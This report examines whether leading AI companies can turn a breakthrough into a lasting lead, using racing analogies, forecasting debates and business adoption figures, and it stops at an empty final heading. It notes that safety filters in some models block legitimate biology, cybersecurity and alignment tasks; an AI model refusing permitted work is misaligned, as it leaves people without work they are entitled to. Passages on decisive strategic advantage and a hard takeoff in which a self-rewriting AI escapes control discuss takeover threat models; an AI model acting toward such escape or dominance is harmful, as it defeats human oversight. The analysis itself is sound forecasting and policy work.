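# First-mover advantage and racing among AI companies after a breakthrough

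## What does it mean for an AI company to be ahead?

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as "agents", which can spend hours writing software or analysing documents with little supervision. A frontier lab is a company that trains models equal or close to the best in existence. The newsletter One Useful Thing counted three companies at the frontier in mid-2026, all American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

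"Everyone in the AI industry feels like they're in a race," according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the field in the second quarter of that year. In business economics, a first-mover advantage is a benefit that a company gets from being first and that an equally good later arrival would not get. If a bank builds its systems around the first good model and then finds it too much trouble to switch, the model's supplier has a first-mover advantage. But if the bank stays only because the model is still the best on the market, the supplier simply has a better product, and the benefit ends when a competitor offers a better one. A fast follower is a company that lets others go first and then copies or matches them quickly and more cheaply.

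### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

When people say that an AI company has made a breakthrough, they may mean that its researchers have found a new method, that it has a new model working internally, or that it has released one.

A method is a way of building or training models that gives better results than earlier ways. Customers don't benefit from it until somebody spends the money to apply it, and it is hard to keep secret because researchers can publish it or take it to a new employer. Once a company has a working model, its staff can use it, including for research on the next one. Release means making the model available to outside users. That is usually when competitors learn what the model can do and customers begin to pay for it.

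GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, shows how far apart these dates can be. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the product of years of research and large investments in training, so some of its methods are much older than the model. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, the training data run to April 30, 2026, and the model was released on September 3. The model therefore cannot have been finished before the end of April, and outsiders waited up to four months for it. People were already using it during part of that time, since OpenAI announced at launch that Astra had helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

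The company that releases a model first may not be the first to have one working. If two companies release comparable models a week apart, the later company did not copy the earlier release, because training a frontier model takes more than a week. It may have had its model working sooner and tested it for longer.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Building a cutting-edge AI model takes data, research staff and compute, which is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Second Thoughts estimates that such a model costs billions of dollars, and counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much.

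Researchers begin with small experiments to find out which methods are worth a large training run. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. It stores what it learns in its parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. The company then tests what the model can do, whether it behaves as intended, and how easily somebody could misuse it. OpenAI describes internal and external testing of GPT-6 Astra, some of it with automated attackers that try to make the model misbehave.

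A company in a hurry can act at several of these points. More chips allow a bigger training run, or several at once. Better methods produce more capable models with the same chips, and better tools let each researcher try more ideas in a week. The company can also shorten testing, which brings the release forward without improving the technology. A burst of new releases therefore does not by itself prove that AI is advancing faster.

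### Measuring a lead in points and in months

A capability lead is how much better the leader's models are than the follower's at a given moment, measured on some scale. A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If the gap is *g* points and the follower gains *r* points a month, the time lead is *g*/*r* months. A six-point gap is a three-month lead over a company that gains two points a month, and a one-year lead over a company that gains half a point a month.

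When the whole field is moving fast, two companies can be close in time but far apart in ability. If a follower retraces the leader's path exactly three months late, it will still be three months behind once both are improving twice as fast, but the difference between what their models can do will have doubled. When progress has nearly stalled, a follower whose models are almost as good as the leader's may need years to close the remaining gap.

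The size of a time lead also depends on whether it is measured from when each company has a working model or from when it releases one. If the leader has a working model four months before the follower but keeps it private for those four months, and the follower releases its own immediately, the two companies appear even to the public.

### Who leads in December 2026

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many companies and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Version 5, introduced on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. About 60% of the index is based on test questions or answers that the firm or its partners keep private, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test.

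Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, ranking first of 74 models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had 57, so its score is about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.

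Meta has been well behind these three companies, despite its spending. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, though Meta has since launched a successor, Muse Wonder. The strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from China. One Useful Thing put them typically six to twelve months behind the frontier.

OpenAI gained five points in about eleven weeks, from September 3 to November 17. At that rate, it would need six or seven weeks to gain the three points that separate it from Fable 5.2. This estimate is crude because it is based on only two releases and leaves out anything either company has not released. Still, it suggests that a lead of a few points at the top of the table amounts to weeks rather than years.

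A different test can put a different company first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from 206 hard tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9%. Google's best model is about two points behind OpenAI's on the Intelligence Index, but gets little more than half of OpenAI's score on GDPx. The difficulty of GDPx probably explains part of this. Kan and colleagues say the top score was 12% when the benchmark launched, which left plenty of room for the best models' scores to differ.

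Their scores also reflect safety filters, which in Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes block tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). A blocked task counts as a failure. OpenAI still leads when Kan and colleagues leave those fields out and give partial credit for legal and financial work, but readers might reasonably use one version of the table to judge a model's ability and another to judge its usefulness.

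Which company is ahead also depends on the subject being tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to compare the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had out before their November releases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics with 170, but it trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167. If software engineering is what speeds up AI research, Anthropic's lower overall score was not much of a disadvantage.

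A single score also leaves out which version of the test was used and how much compute the model could use on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, almost exactly what Fable 5.2 has now, but the firm replaced several tests with harder ones in between, so the similar scores do not show that Anthropic made no progress. Since October, the firm has published a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis also measured GPT-6 Astra at 43 on its lowest effort setting and 57 on its highest, a difference far larger than the gap between Anthropic's best model and Google's. Fable 5.2 ranks first, but it costs an average of $26.54 per task, against $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra, and takes more than twice as long.

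A lead often makes very little difference to people who use the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the lower-ranked Opus 5.5, and that it is worth its price on difficult, complex or long tasks. The top-ranked model may also be unable to do a researcher's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

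The order near the top has also been unstable within a single year. In the spring, Second Thoughts called Google "the most surprising failure" among the companies with enough money to compete. SemiAnalysis had gone further and predicted the demise of Google's Gemini models. In November, Kan and colleagues withdrew that prediction, though they still place Google decisively behind Anthropic and OpenAI in nearly every field they test.

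All of these rankings compare models that testers can access, but companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. Second Thoughts reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were working with Claude Mythos, then the company's best model, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safety guardrails.

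Anthropic has kept that arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The company also says that, before the release, the model had helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A public ranking therefore shows the minimum capability each company has, but gives little information about how the models still in testing would rank.

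### Two claims about what a lead does

After a breakthrough, people commonly predict that the leader's advantage will compound until nobody can catch up. Second Thoughts sums up the usual argument: whoever has the best AI uses it to speed up its own research, and competitors fall further and further behind. This report calls that mechanism the AI-assisted research loop, meaning the use of AI models to do the research that produces better AI models. Many writers call it recursive self-improvement. A commercial version of the prediction doesn't depend on this loop. In that version, success attracts investors, customers and skilled staff, who make the next success more likely.

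People also predict that the breakthrough will make everyone go faster. A strong release shows the other companies what is possible and threatens their sales, so they spend more and develop their own models faster. The leader then speeds up in response. The image of racing cars leaving a sharp turn conflates this prediction with the one about compounding.

The claim that a release makes rivals speed up and the claim that a leader's advantage helps it get further ahead can each be true without the other. If rivals are already using every chip and dollar they can get, a release won't change their behaviour, but the leader's advantage may still help it pull further ahead. A time lead that grew from one generation of models to the next would be evidence of that. Or rivals may react strongly and overtake, with first place changing hands every few months and the whole field moving faster than it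 otherwise would. The two claims are also in some tension, because a company that believed it couldn't catch the leader would have little reason to spend billions trying, unless it thought second place was worth the money.

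## What does the comparison with racing cars on a sharp turn show?

Racing cars bunch up when they brake for a sharp bend. For a few seconds, the first car out accelerates on the straight while the one behind is still in the corner. The distance between them grows, even though the cars are identical and equally well driven. In the comparison, the bend is an AI breakthrough, and the first company through it seems to pull away from the others.

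Suppose two cars leave the bend three seconds apart, each at 20 metres per second, so the gap between them is 60 metres. Once both are doing 70 metres per second, the gap is 210 metres. The second driver sees the leader pull away but still passes every point on the track three seconds later. If distance stands for capability, the capability lead has more than tripled while the time lead hasn't changed.

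The second driver's position looks even worse while the cars are accelerating. If each car gains 10 metres per second every second, the leader takes five seconds to reach full speed. At that moment the follower has been on the straight for only two seconds and is travelling at 40 metres per second. The gap is 165 metres and is growing by 30 metres a second. Dividing the gap by the follower's speed gives just over four seconds, so an observer may conclude that the time lead is growing too. Three seconds later both cars are at full speed, and the gap stops growing at 210 metres. In the same way, a company that has just applied a new method can seem to be pulling away even if its competitor is about to make the same jump.

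In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used a similar comparison to explain what was wrong with an argument he had made two years earlier. He imagined two identical cars accelerating one after the other up the on-ramp to a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead on the motorway, however much the distance between them has grown.

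### The algebra of a constant time lead

Let *L*(*t*) be the leader's capability at time *t*, and suppose that the follower repeats the leader's path τ months later. The follower's capability is then *L*(*t* − τ), and the capability lead is

*L*(*t*) − *L*(*t* − τ) ≈ τ × the leader's current speed.

The approximation is good when the speed changes little within τ months. The exact gap is τ times the leader's average speed over those months, which is why the cars were 165 metres apart rather than 210 when the leader reached full speed. The time lead is always τ, because the follower reaches today's *L*(*t*) at time *t* + τ, whether progress is steady, exponential or faster than exponential.

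Compounding alone does not lengthen a lead measured in time. AI-assisted research speeds up each company as it reaches the same stage, like cars that accelerate at the same point on a road. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays the same amount of time behind the first.

The leader's time lead grows only if it has something that the follower will not get on reaching the same point. A contract that ties up most of the available chips would be enough, and customers who refuse to switch might be too. The follower is then like a slower car. If it needs twelve months for a stretch that took the leader six, it falls another six months behind. But a follower that can copy some of the leader's work covers the same stretch in less time than the leader did.

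### When the wind pushes both cars

Kokotajlo's original argument went beyond market share to decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2014 for a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". One common view was that a single AI project could get this far ahead only if AI improved in a sudden jump, because in a gradual or "soft" takeoff many projects would share in the progress and keep one another in check.

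Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave a chance of 30% or more that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He began with military history, arguing that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years before. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves out of date about a decade later. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

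Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how one project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. The leader therefore only needs more private innovations than any other single project has. If a project with more innovations also does faster research, the leader's collection of private innovations grows fastest.

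He expected the leader's secrets to stay private for long enough, because leaking and spying would continue at roughly their current speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also thought the leader would not have to sell its secrets to survive. Investors or a parent company could fund it for about five years, as Google's parent was then funding the loss-making AI company DeepMind.

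The 2021 review corrects one step, in which Kokotajlo had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas private, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its time lead stays fixed, as on the on-ramp. Realistically, though, a project gets many of its ideas from others. He supposed that the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas and takes the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind that supplies 90% of the lead car's acceleration and blows equally hard on the car behind.

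The wind changes the result because it reaches both cars at the same moment, wherever they are on the road. With the ramp, the second car sped up only when it reached the place where the first had. A company's private model is like the ramp, since a competitor must build its own before it benefits. A published method is more like the wind, since it becomes available to both companies at the same time.

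Suppose two companies each improve by one unit a month and the leader is six units ahead, which is a six-month lead. Public research then speeds up and gives each company nine units a month. The leader adds one unit a month of its own, and the follower adds 0.9. After twenty months the gap has grown to eight units, but the follower is now improving by almost ten units a month and could cover that gap in about 0.8 months. A six-month lead at the new speed would require a gap of about sixty units.

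This defeated the 2019 argument, which needed a project to enter the takeoff with a lead of up to three years and then keep it. Kokotajlo now thought that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the 20th century, at least for a project that produced only a small part of the general progress. A takeoff is soft largely because no single project produces most of the progress. He advised against including the old post in a review of the best writing from 2019.

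### How much of the argument survives

Readers who replied to the correction wanted to keep more of the original argument than Kokotajlo himself did. One said that the flaw changed the time margins but not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but he thought his reasoning now supported something close to the opposite conclusion, that leads shrink by themselves more strongly when progress is more widely spread.

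Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. "Maybe," he answered, and called his model "a bit janky". The old argument still fails if the lead is measured in ideas. Thirty years at one unit a month is 360 units. At ten units a month, the same 360 units take only three years, which is why a shorter lead seemed to be enough. But a project that was three years ahead before the acceleration leads by only 36 units, and has to increase that lead tenfold to reach 360.

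A better objection was that spying and leaking may not speed up along with the technology, which would make it easier to hoard many ideas before any get out. Kokotajlo agreed, and was comfortable predicting that a decisive strategic advantage was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. He didn't know whether the effect was strong enough to overcome the wind.

Progress may also be uneven. If the early discoveries in each field are the easy ones, a project that opens up a new field will advance in a burst and then slow down, so different projects might get far ahead in different fields. Kokotajlo guessed that world domination would need many capabilities at once, so the bursts might average out across projects, but he wasn't sure of this either.

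Much depends on the leader's share of the progress. Kokotajlo thought that 30% of the strategically relevant research inside one corporation, at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, would probably be enough. Judging by the toy numbers, the follower must also have much less private research than the leader. If the leader adds three private units a month to seven public ones, and the follower has no research of its own, the gap grows from six units to 66 in twenty months. That is more than nine months of progress at the follower's speed. But if the follower finds 2.7 private units a month, the gap reaches only twelve units, and the time lead is a little over a month. The second case seems closer to the present situation, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do a great deal of secret research.

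### Other versions of the picture

In Chinese technology policy, the curve represents a follower's chance to overtake the leader. DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019) reports that Sun Ninghui, the director of a computing institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used the phrase "overtaking on curves" in a 2016 interview. He meant catching up with foreign advances and looking for an opportunity to pull ahead on the same technological track. DigiChina's example is the Loongson processor, which Chinese engineers based on an existing American chip design.

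Sun distinguished overtaking on curves from overtaking by an "alternative route", where a company develops its own technology and avoids established competitors. His example was Cambricon, a start-up that made AI chips instead of competing in Qualcomm's existing market. Many Chinese technology experts preferred the alternative route, but few companies could make such breakthroughs, so the government also backed overtaking on curves and upgrading imported technology.

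The Chinese phrase describes the way into a bend, and the story of the escaping leader describes the way out. When the leading car brakes from 70 to 20 metres per second, a three-second gap shrinks from 210 metres to 60, and a bold driver behind can get past. The gap widens again as the cars leave the bend. An industry might be entering a bend when the usual way of improving its products stops working, or when a new method makes much of the leader's experience useless. It is hard to tell at the time whether an industry is entering or leaving the bend.

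In cycling, the leader can fall back because the rider in front bears the headwind while the others shelter behind. Benn Stancil's *Leaderbored*, an essay written the week after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, applies this to the shortage of AI chips. A company can use its chips to train a better model or to run its current one for customers. When it builds the best model, many customers arrive, and it is tempted to move chips from training to serving them. Its competitors have fewer customers to serve, so they can put more of their chips into training, and one of them takes the lead. The customers then move to the new leader, which faces the same problem.

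Stancil finds this pattern in the industry's recent history. OpenAI dominated in 2023 and 2024, and then Google had the best new models. Anthropic next won over programmers with Claude Opus 4.5 but struggled to find enough computers to run it, while OpenAI was building GPT-5.5.

He admits that he is simplifying, since companies can't freely switch chips from one use to the other and also depend on researchers and data. First place would change hands in much the same way without any headwind, because companies finish their big models at different times. The customers also bring in money, which pays for more chips once they are built. So the headwind probably shortens leads during a chip shortage and should weaken if supply catches up.

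By August 2026, a yellow flag seemed a better comparison than a sharp turn. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the state of the industry to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back, and OpenAI had announced a pause in some development. Siegler called the analogy imperfect, mainly because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic adopted delays at the end of November, including a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve the next. These delays are not part of a formal agreement between companies either. A Formula 1 driver can slow down without losing position because overtaking is banned, but a company that stops while the others continue at full speed loses a week of its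 lead every week.

### Is there a finish line?

A three-second lead can decide a car race because the race ends. If it never ended, the leading car would only reach each point on the track three seconds before the next car. Politicians often talk as if competition in AI also had an end. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

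Scott Alexander doubts this in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race and got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford were early with cars, but Toyota and Tesla later became just as important. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. In Alexander's view, AI is more like the stealth bomber, because the inventor's enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse. He argues that a country two years behind in AI has worse AI but can catch up.

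These examples are less comforting for a company than for a country. Being early made Edison, Benz and Ford rich, though it didn't make them unbeatable. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who'll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman similarly expects being first to matter in only some areas.

Alexander allowed one exception, a "hard takeoff", in which AI crosses a threshold and improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind finds its rival has fusion power and starships. He doubted this would happen while chips remained a bottleneck. He also thought it was no reason to hurry, because nobody would have time to correct an AI that rewrote itself many times in one night, and the company that "won" would lose control of it. He criticised people who dismiss that danger because they see AI as just another technology, but then refuse to slow down because they say they have to win.

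Katja Grace, who writes the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, distinguishes how people behave from what is in their interest. A room full of chess champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for draughts, they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, several companies may be building AI as fast as possible even though going fast is a bad strategy, even for a selfish company. She compares this to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

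Grace's distinction matters because companies use the race to excuse the risks they impose on others and to explain why there is no point in trying to coordinate. If speed isn't in anybody's interest, both excuses fail. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd". Many people in the industry would prefer not to race, but they believe they cannot safely slow down on their own and want governments or rivals to impose restraint. Grace would reply that they may be wrong to think they are in a race.

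The best answer to both writers is that a race can have a winner without a finish line if the cars keep accelerating hard enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes this argument about national economies. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. The essay uses the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* sets the pace of growth.

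In an example with *k* = 0.05 and time in years, the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. After five years the leader is at 4 and the follower at 1.33, so the ratio has grown from two to three. After nine years they are at 20 and 1.8, a ratio of eleven. The follower is exactly ten years behind throughout. (The formula gives the leader infinite output in year ten, so no real economy could follow it that far.) A constant time lead can therefore end in complete dominance, a larger advantage than the on-ramp picture first suggests.

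Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, then considers how this could fail. Because countries trade, a leader with a quarter of world output would compete with a trading bloc that had the other three quarters, and the bloc would outgrow it. The leader would need more than half of world output. That is conceivable, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Davidson finds it a stronger objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A single company would be less likely to do so, though Davidson still finds the possibility "strikingly plausible".

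In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that copying would be too slow to matter. Engineers who take apart a foreign product work at human speed, and by the time they understand it, a leader progressing at 100 times the normal pace will have replaced it. Spying would also stop yielding secrets once AI systems did the research, because no human would know them. Davidson saw no reason for invention to speed up more than copying if both sides had AI.

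Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo meant one with no comparable AI, or with much weaker AI. Davidson estimated that if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, a six-month lead would give the leader about a million times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). He agreed that the follower might then copy too slowly to catch up while the acceleration lasted. But he expected it to get almost equally good AI once the acceleration ended, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo thought the leader's factories would be too far ahead by then.

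At 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals fifty years of ordinary progress. The six or seven weeks that separated OpenAI's best public model from Anthropic's in November would equal about twelve years. That is still a large lead, but it is well short of the thirty years in Kokotajlo's original argument, and it assumes the follower could not copy the leader at any point in those weeks. The case for a finish line is therefore much weaker for companies that are weeks apart than for a country with a long head start.

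Parker Whitfill points out another way for the follower to catch up. Suppose that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to build the next model, having spent far less than OpenAI. The leader can prevent this by keeping its strongest model to itself, and Kokotajlo expects it to do so and sell only the second-best. But the leader would then give up sales, and withholding the model wouldn't protect its lead if another company were willing to sell one nearly as strong. Davidson thought this could happen if two American projects were closely matched.

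## Do customers, money and talent stay with whoever was first?

After releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI led the industry for about three years with little serious competition, according to Steve Newman's essay on the state of AI in Second Thoughts. If early success brings customers, money and talent that later companies can't get, nobody should have been able to overtake OpenAI.

Commercial success lengthens a company's time lead only if it brings rewards that a follower never gets. A company that always comes second misses the rewards that depend on having the best models on the market. It still gets the rewards that depend on how good its own models are, but a few months later than the leader.

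### What happened to earlier pioneers

In 1988, the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced first-mover advantage to three sources. A pioneer may have technology that others can't easily copy, it may buy up scarce assets before anyone else does, or its customers may find it expensive or difficult to switch. Ten years later they added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) recommends suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a plausible mechanism.

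Pioneers also help their competitors by teaching buyers what the product is for and finding out which technical approaches fail. Lieberman and Montgomery cite 1981 research by Edwin Mansfield in which imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. They also warn that a highly skilled company may both arrive first and succeed without its early arrival having helped it.

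*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) examined how often pioneers keep their lead. Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at about 30%, but most relied on surveys of companies that had survived. In the main database, 52% of the companies described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written while each market was developing, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. They covered 50 product categories, 36 of them in detail, and counted a company as a pioneer only if it was the first to sell the product.

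By this measure, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning their brand had disappeared from the category. The average market share was 10% for all pioneers and 19% for the survivors, and only four of the 36 still led their category. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

The companies that Golder and Tellis call "early leaders", which had the largest share when a market started to grow quickly, did much better than the pioneers. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. Only 8% had failed, their average share was 28%, and 53% still led. In mainframe computers, Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951, IBM entered in 1953, and by 1955 IBM dominated the market. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources. But they selected these companies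 by their success, so we should expect few of them to have failed.

The numbers also depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, behind 3M. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that if every improvement creates a new market, every leader becomes a pioneer and nobody can disprove the theory of first-mover advantage. They do concede that measuring market share instead of profit is a weakness. A pioneer that led for five years and then disappeared may still have made its owners rich.

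*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study that also covered 36 categories, helps to explain which pioneers lose. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology, and they did worse where buyers cared more about quality than variety. Both conditions describe AI fairly well. However, OpenAI may be closer to an early leader than to a pioneer, because Google invented much of the underlying technology and OpenAI turned it into a mass-market product.

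### Business customers since ChatGPT

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles payments for American businesses, publishes a monthly index of the share of its customers that pay for AI. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The table draws on four updates: Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), *Anthropic's breakout month*, and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

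| Month | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic | Pay for any AI | Pay both (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 44.8% | 5.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% | 28.6% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. If 40.6% of businesses pay OpenAI, 44.8% pay Anthropic, and 56.8% pay for any AI, then at least 28.6% must pay both.

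Only one in 25 of these businesses paid Anthropic in January 2025. In April 2026, less than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic passed OpenAI. OpenAI probably kept most of its customers, since a larger share of businesses paid it in October 2026 than a year earlier. Many of them also bought from Anthropic, and at least half of the businesses that pay for AI now pay both companies.

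The heaviest users are even less loyal to one supplier. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) covers businesses that use model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including cheap open-weight ones. In June, the median of these businesses spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median business that paid for AI. Of these heavy users, 93.2% also used Anthropic and 85.8% used OpenAI, the two leading companies. Only 3.6% used neither, so about 83% must have used both.

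In older software markets, customers often stay with a product because they have trained their staff on it and built other systems around it. Ramp judged in May that the cost of switching between OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's models was minimal, and that AI was developing too quickly for the usual loyalty to suppliers to hold. Later figures are consistent with this. Under 2% of businesses paid Elon Musk's xAI in February, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. By October, 6.3% paid the business, now called SpaceXAI, and 2.2 percentage points of that came in a single month. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects a three-way race.

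The index has serious limits. It leaves out consumers, although Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) notes that business customers typically bring in more revenue. It probably understates the use of Google's Gemini models, which come with an office package that most businesses already buy. It also counts a business that spends $20 a month the same as one that spends millions, though Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

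OpenAI's share also jumps oddly in the series, from 32.3% in April to 39.5% in June. Because it slipped slightly in June, it would have had to gain more than seven points in May, after barely growing for a year. A change in Ramp's sample or method may explain part of this, so comparing the two companies within one month is safer than following either over time.

### Which rewards does a follower miss?

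**Revenue.** Customers pay for the best model, the company spends the money on compute, and the extra compute helps it train a better one. A follower that later builds an equally good model can sell it too, but probably for less. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. If prices fall as fast, a company that arrives six months late can charge about a third of what the leader charged. Its costs have also fallen, so it mainly misses the period when the leader could charge more because no other model was as good.

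According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung built a lead in memory chips by entering each new generation first, earning high profits while it had few competitors, and investing that money in the next generation. This strategy can lengthen a time lead, because a company that always enters second never earns those early profits. But it works badly against a rival with another source of income. Google, for example, can pay for its models with advertising revenue no matter how well Anthropic's models sell. Serving customers also uses chips that the leader could otherwise use for training.

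**Investors.** A successful company can raise money against future profits and buy compute years before its customers have paid for it. A follower can raise the same money a little later if investors only want to see a good model, but not if they want to own the likely winner. So far, investors have backed more than one company. Newman counts hundreds of AI start-ups that have raised $100 million or more, and Anthropic raised enough money to catch up with OpenAI.

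Good researchers may prefer to work where the best models are, and those the leader hires are unavailable to its competitors. Newman reports that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch. If better models attract researchers who then improve those models further, the leader could stay ahead considerably longer. The same process could quickly start to favor another company if it takes first place.

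When customers give a model difficult work, the developer can see where the model fails and, if its contracts allow, train on those examples. A follower with few customers learns less, even if its model is equally good. But when the same businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies see much of the same work. Google has enormous amounts of data and still fell behind, which suggests that data alone isn't decisive.

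**Contracts for chips.** When chips are scarce, a company that reserves them leaves fewer for its competitors. OpenAI signed up for data centres early and aggressively, and Newman cites an estimate that it had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. Of all these advantages, this is the easiest to explain by who moved first, because a follower with an equally good model will find the capacity already taken.

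Even so, a contract is worth little unless it covers future production. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A company that held 20% of it and added nothing would have 10% after seven months and 2.5% after 21. Owners may also rent out chips they cannot use. xAI built two giant data centres in record time but couldn't make full use of the first, Colossus 1, and agreed to hand it to Anthropic. This relieved Anthropic's shortage of capacity just after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's customers.

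### Why money was not enough for Google, Meta and xAI

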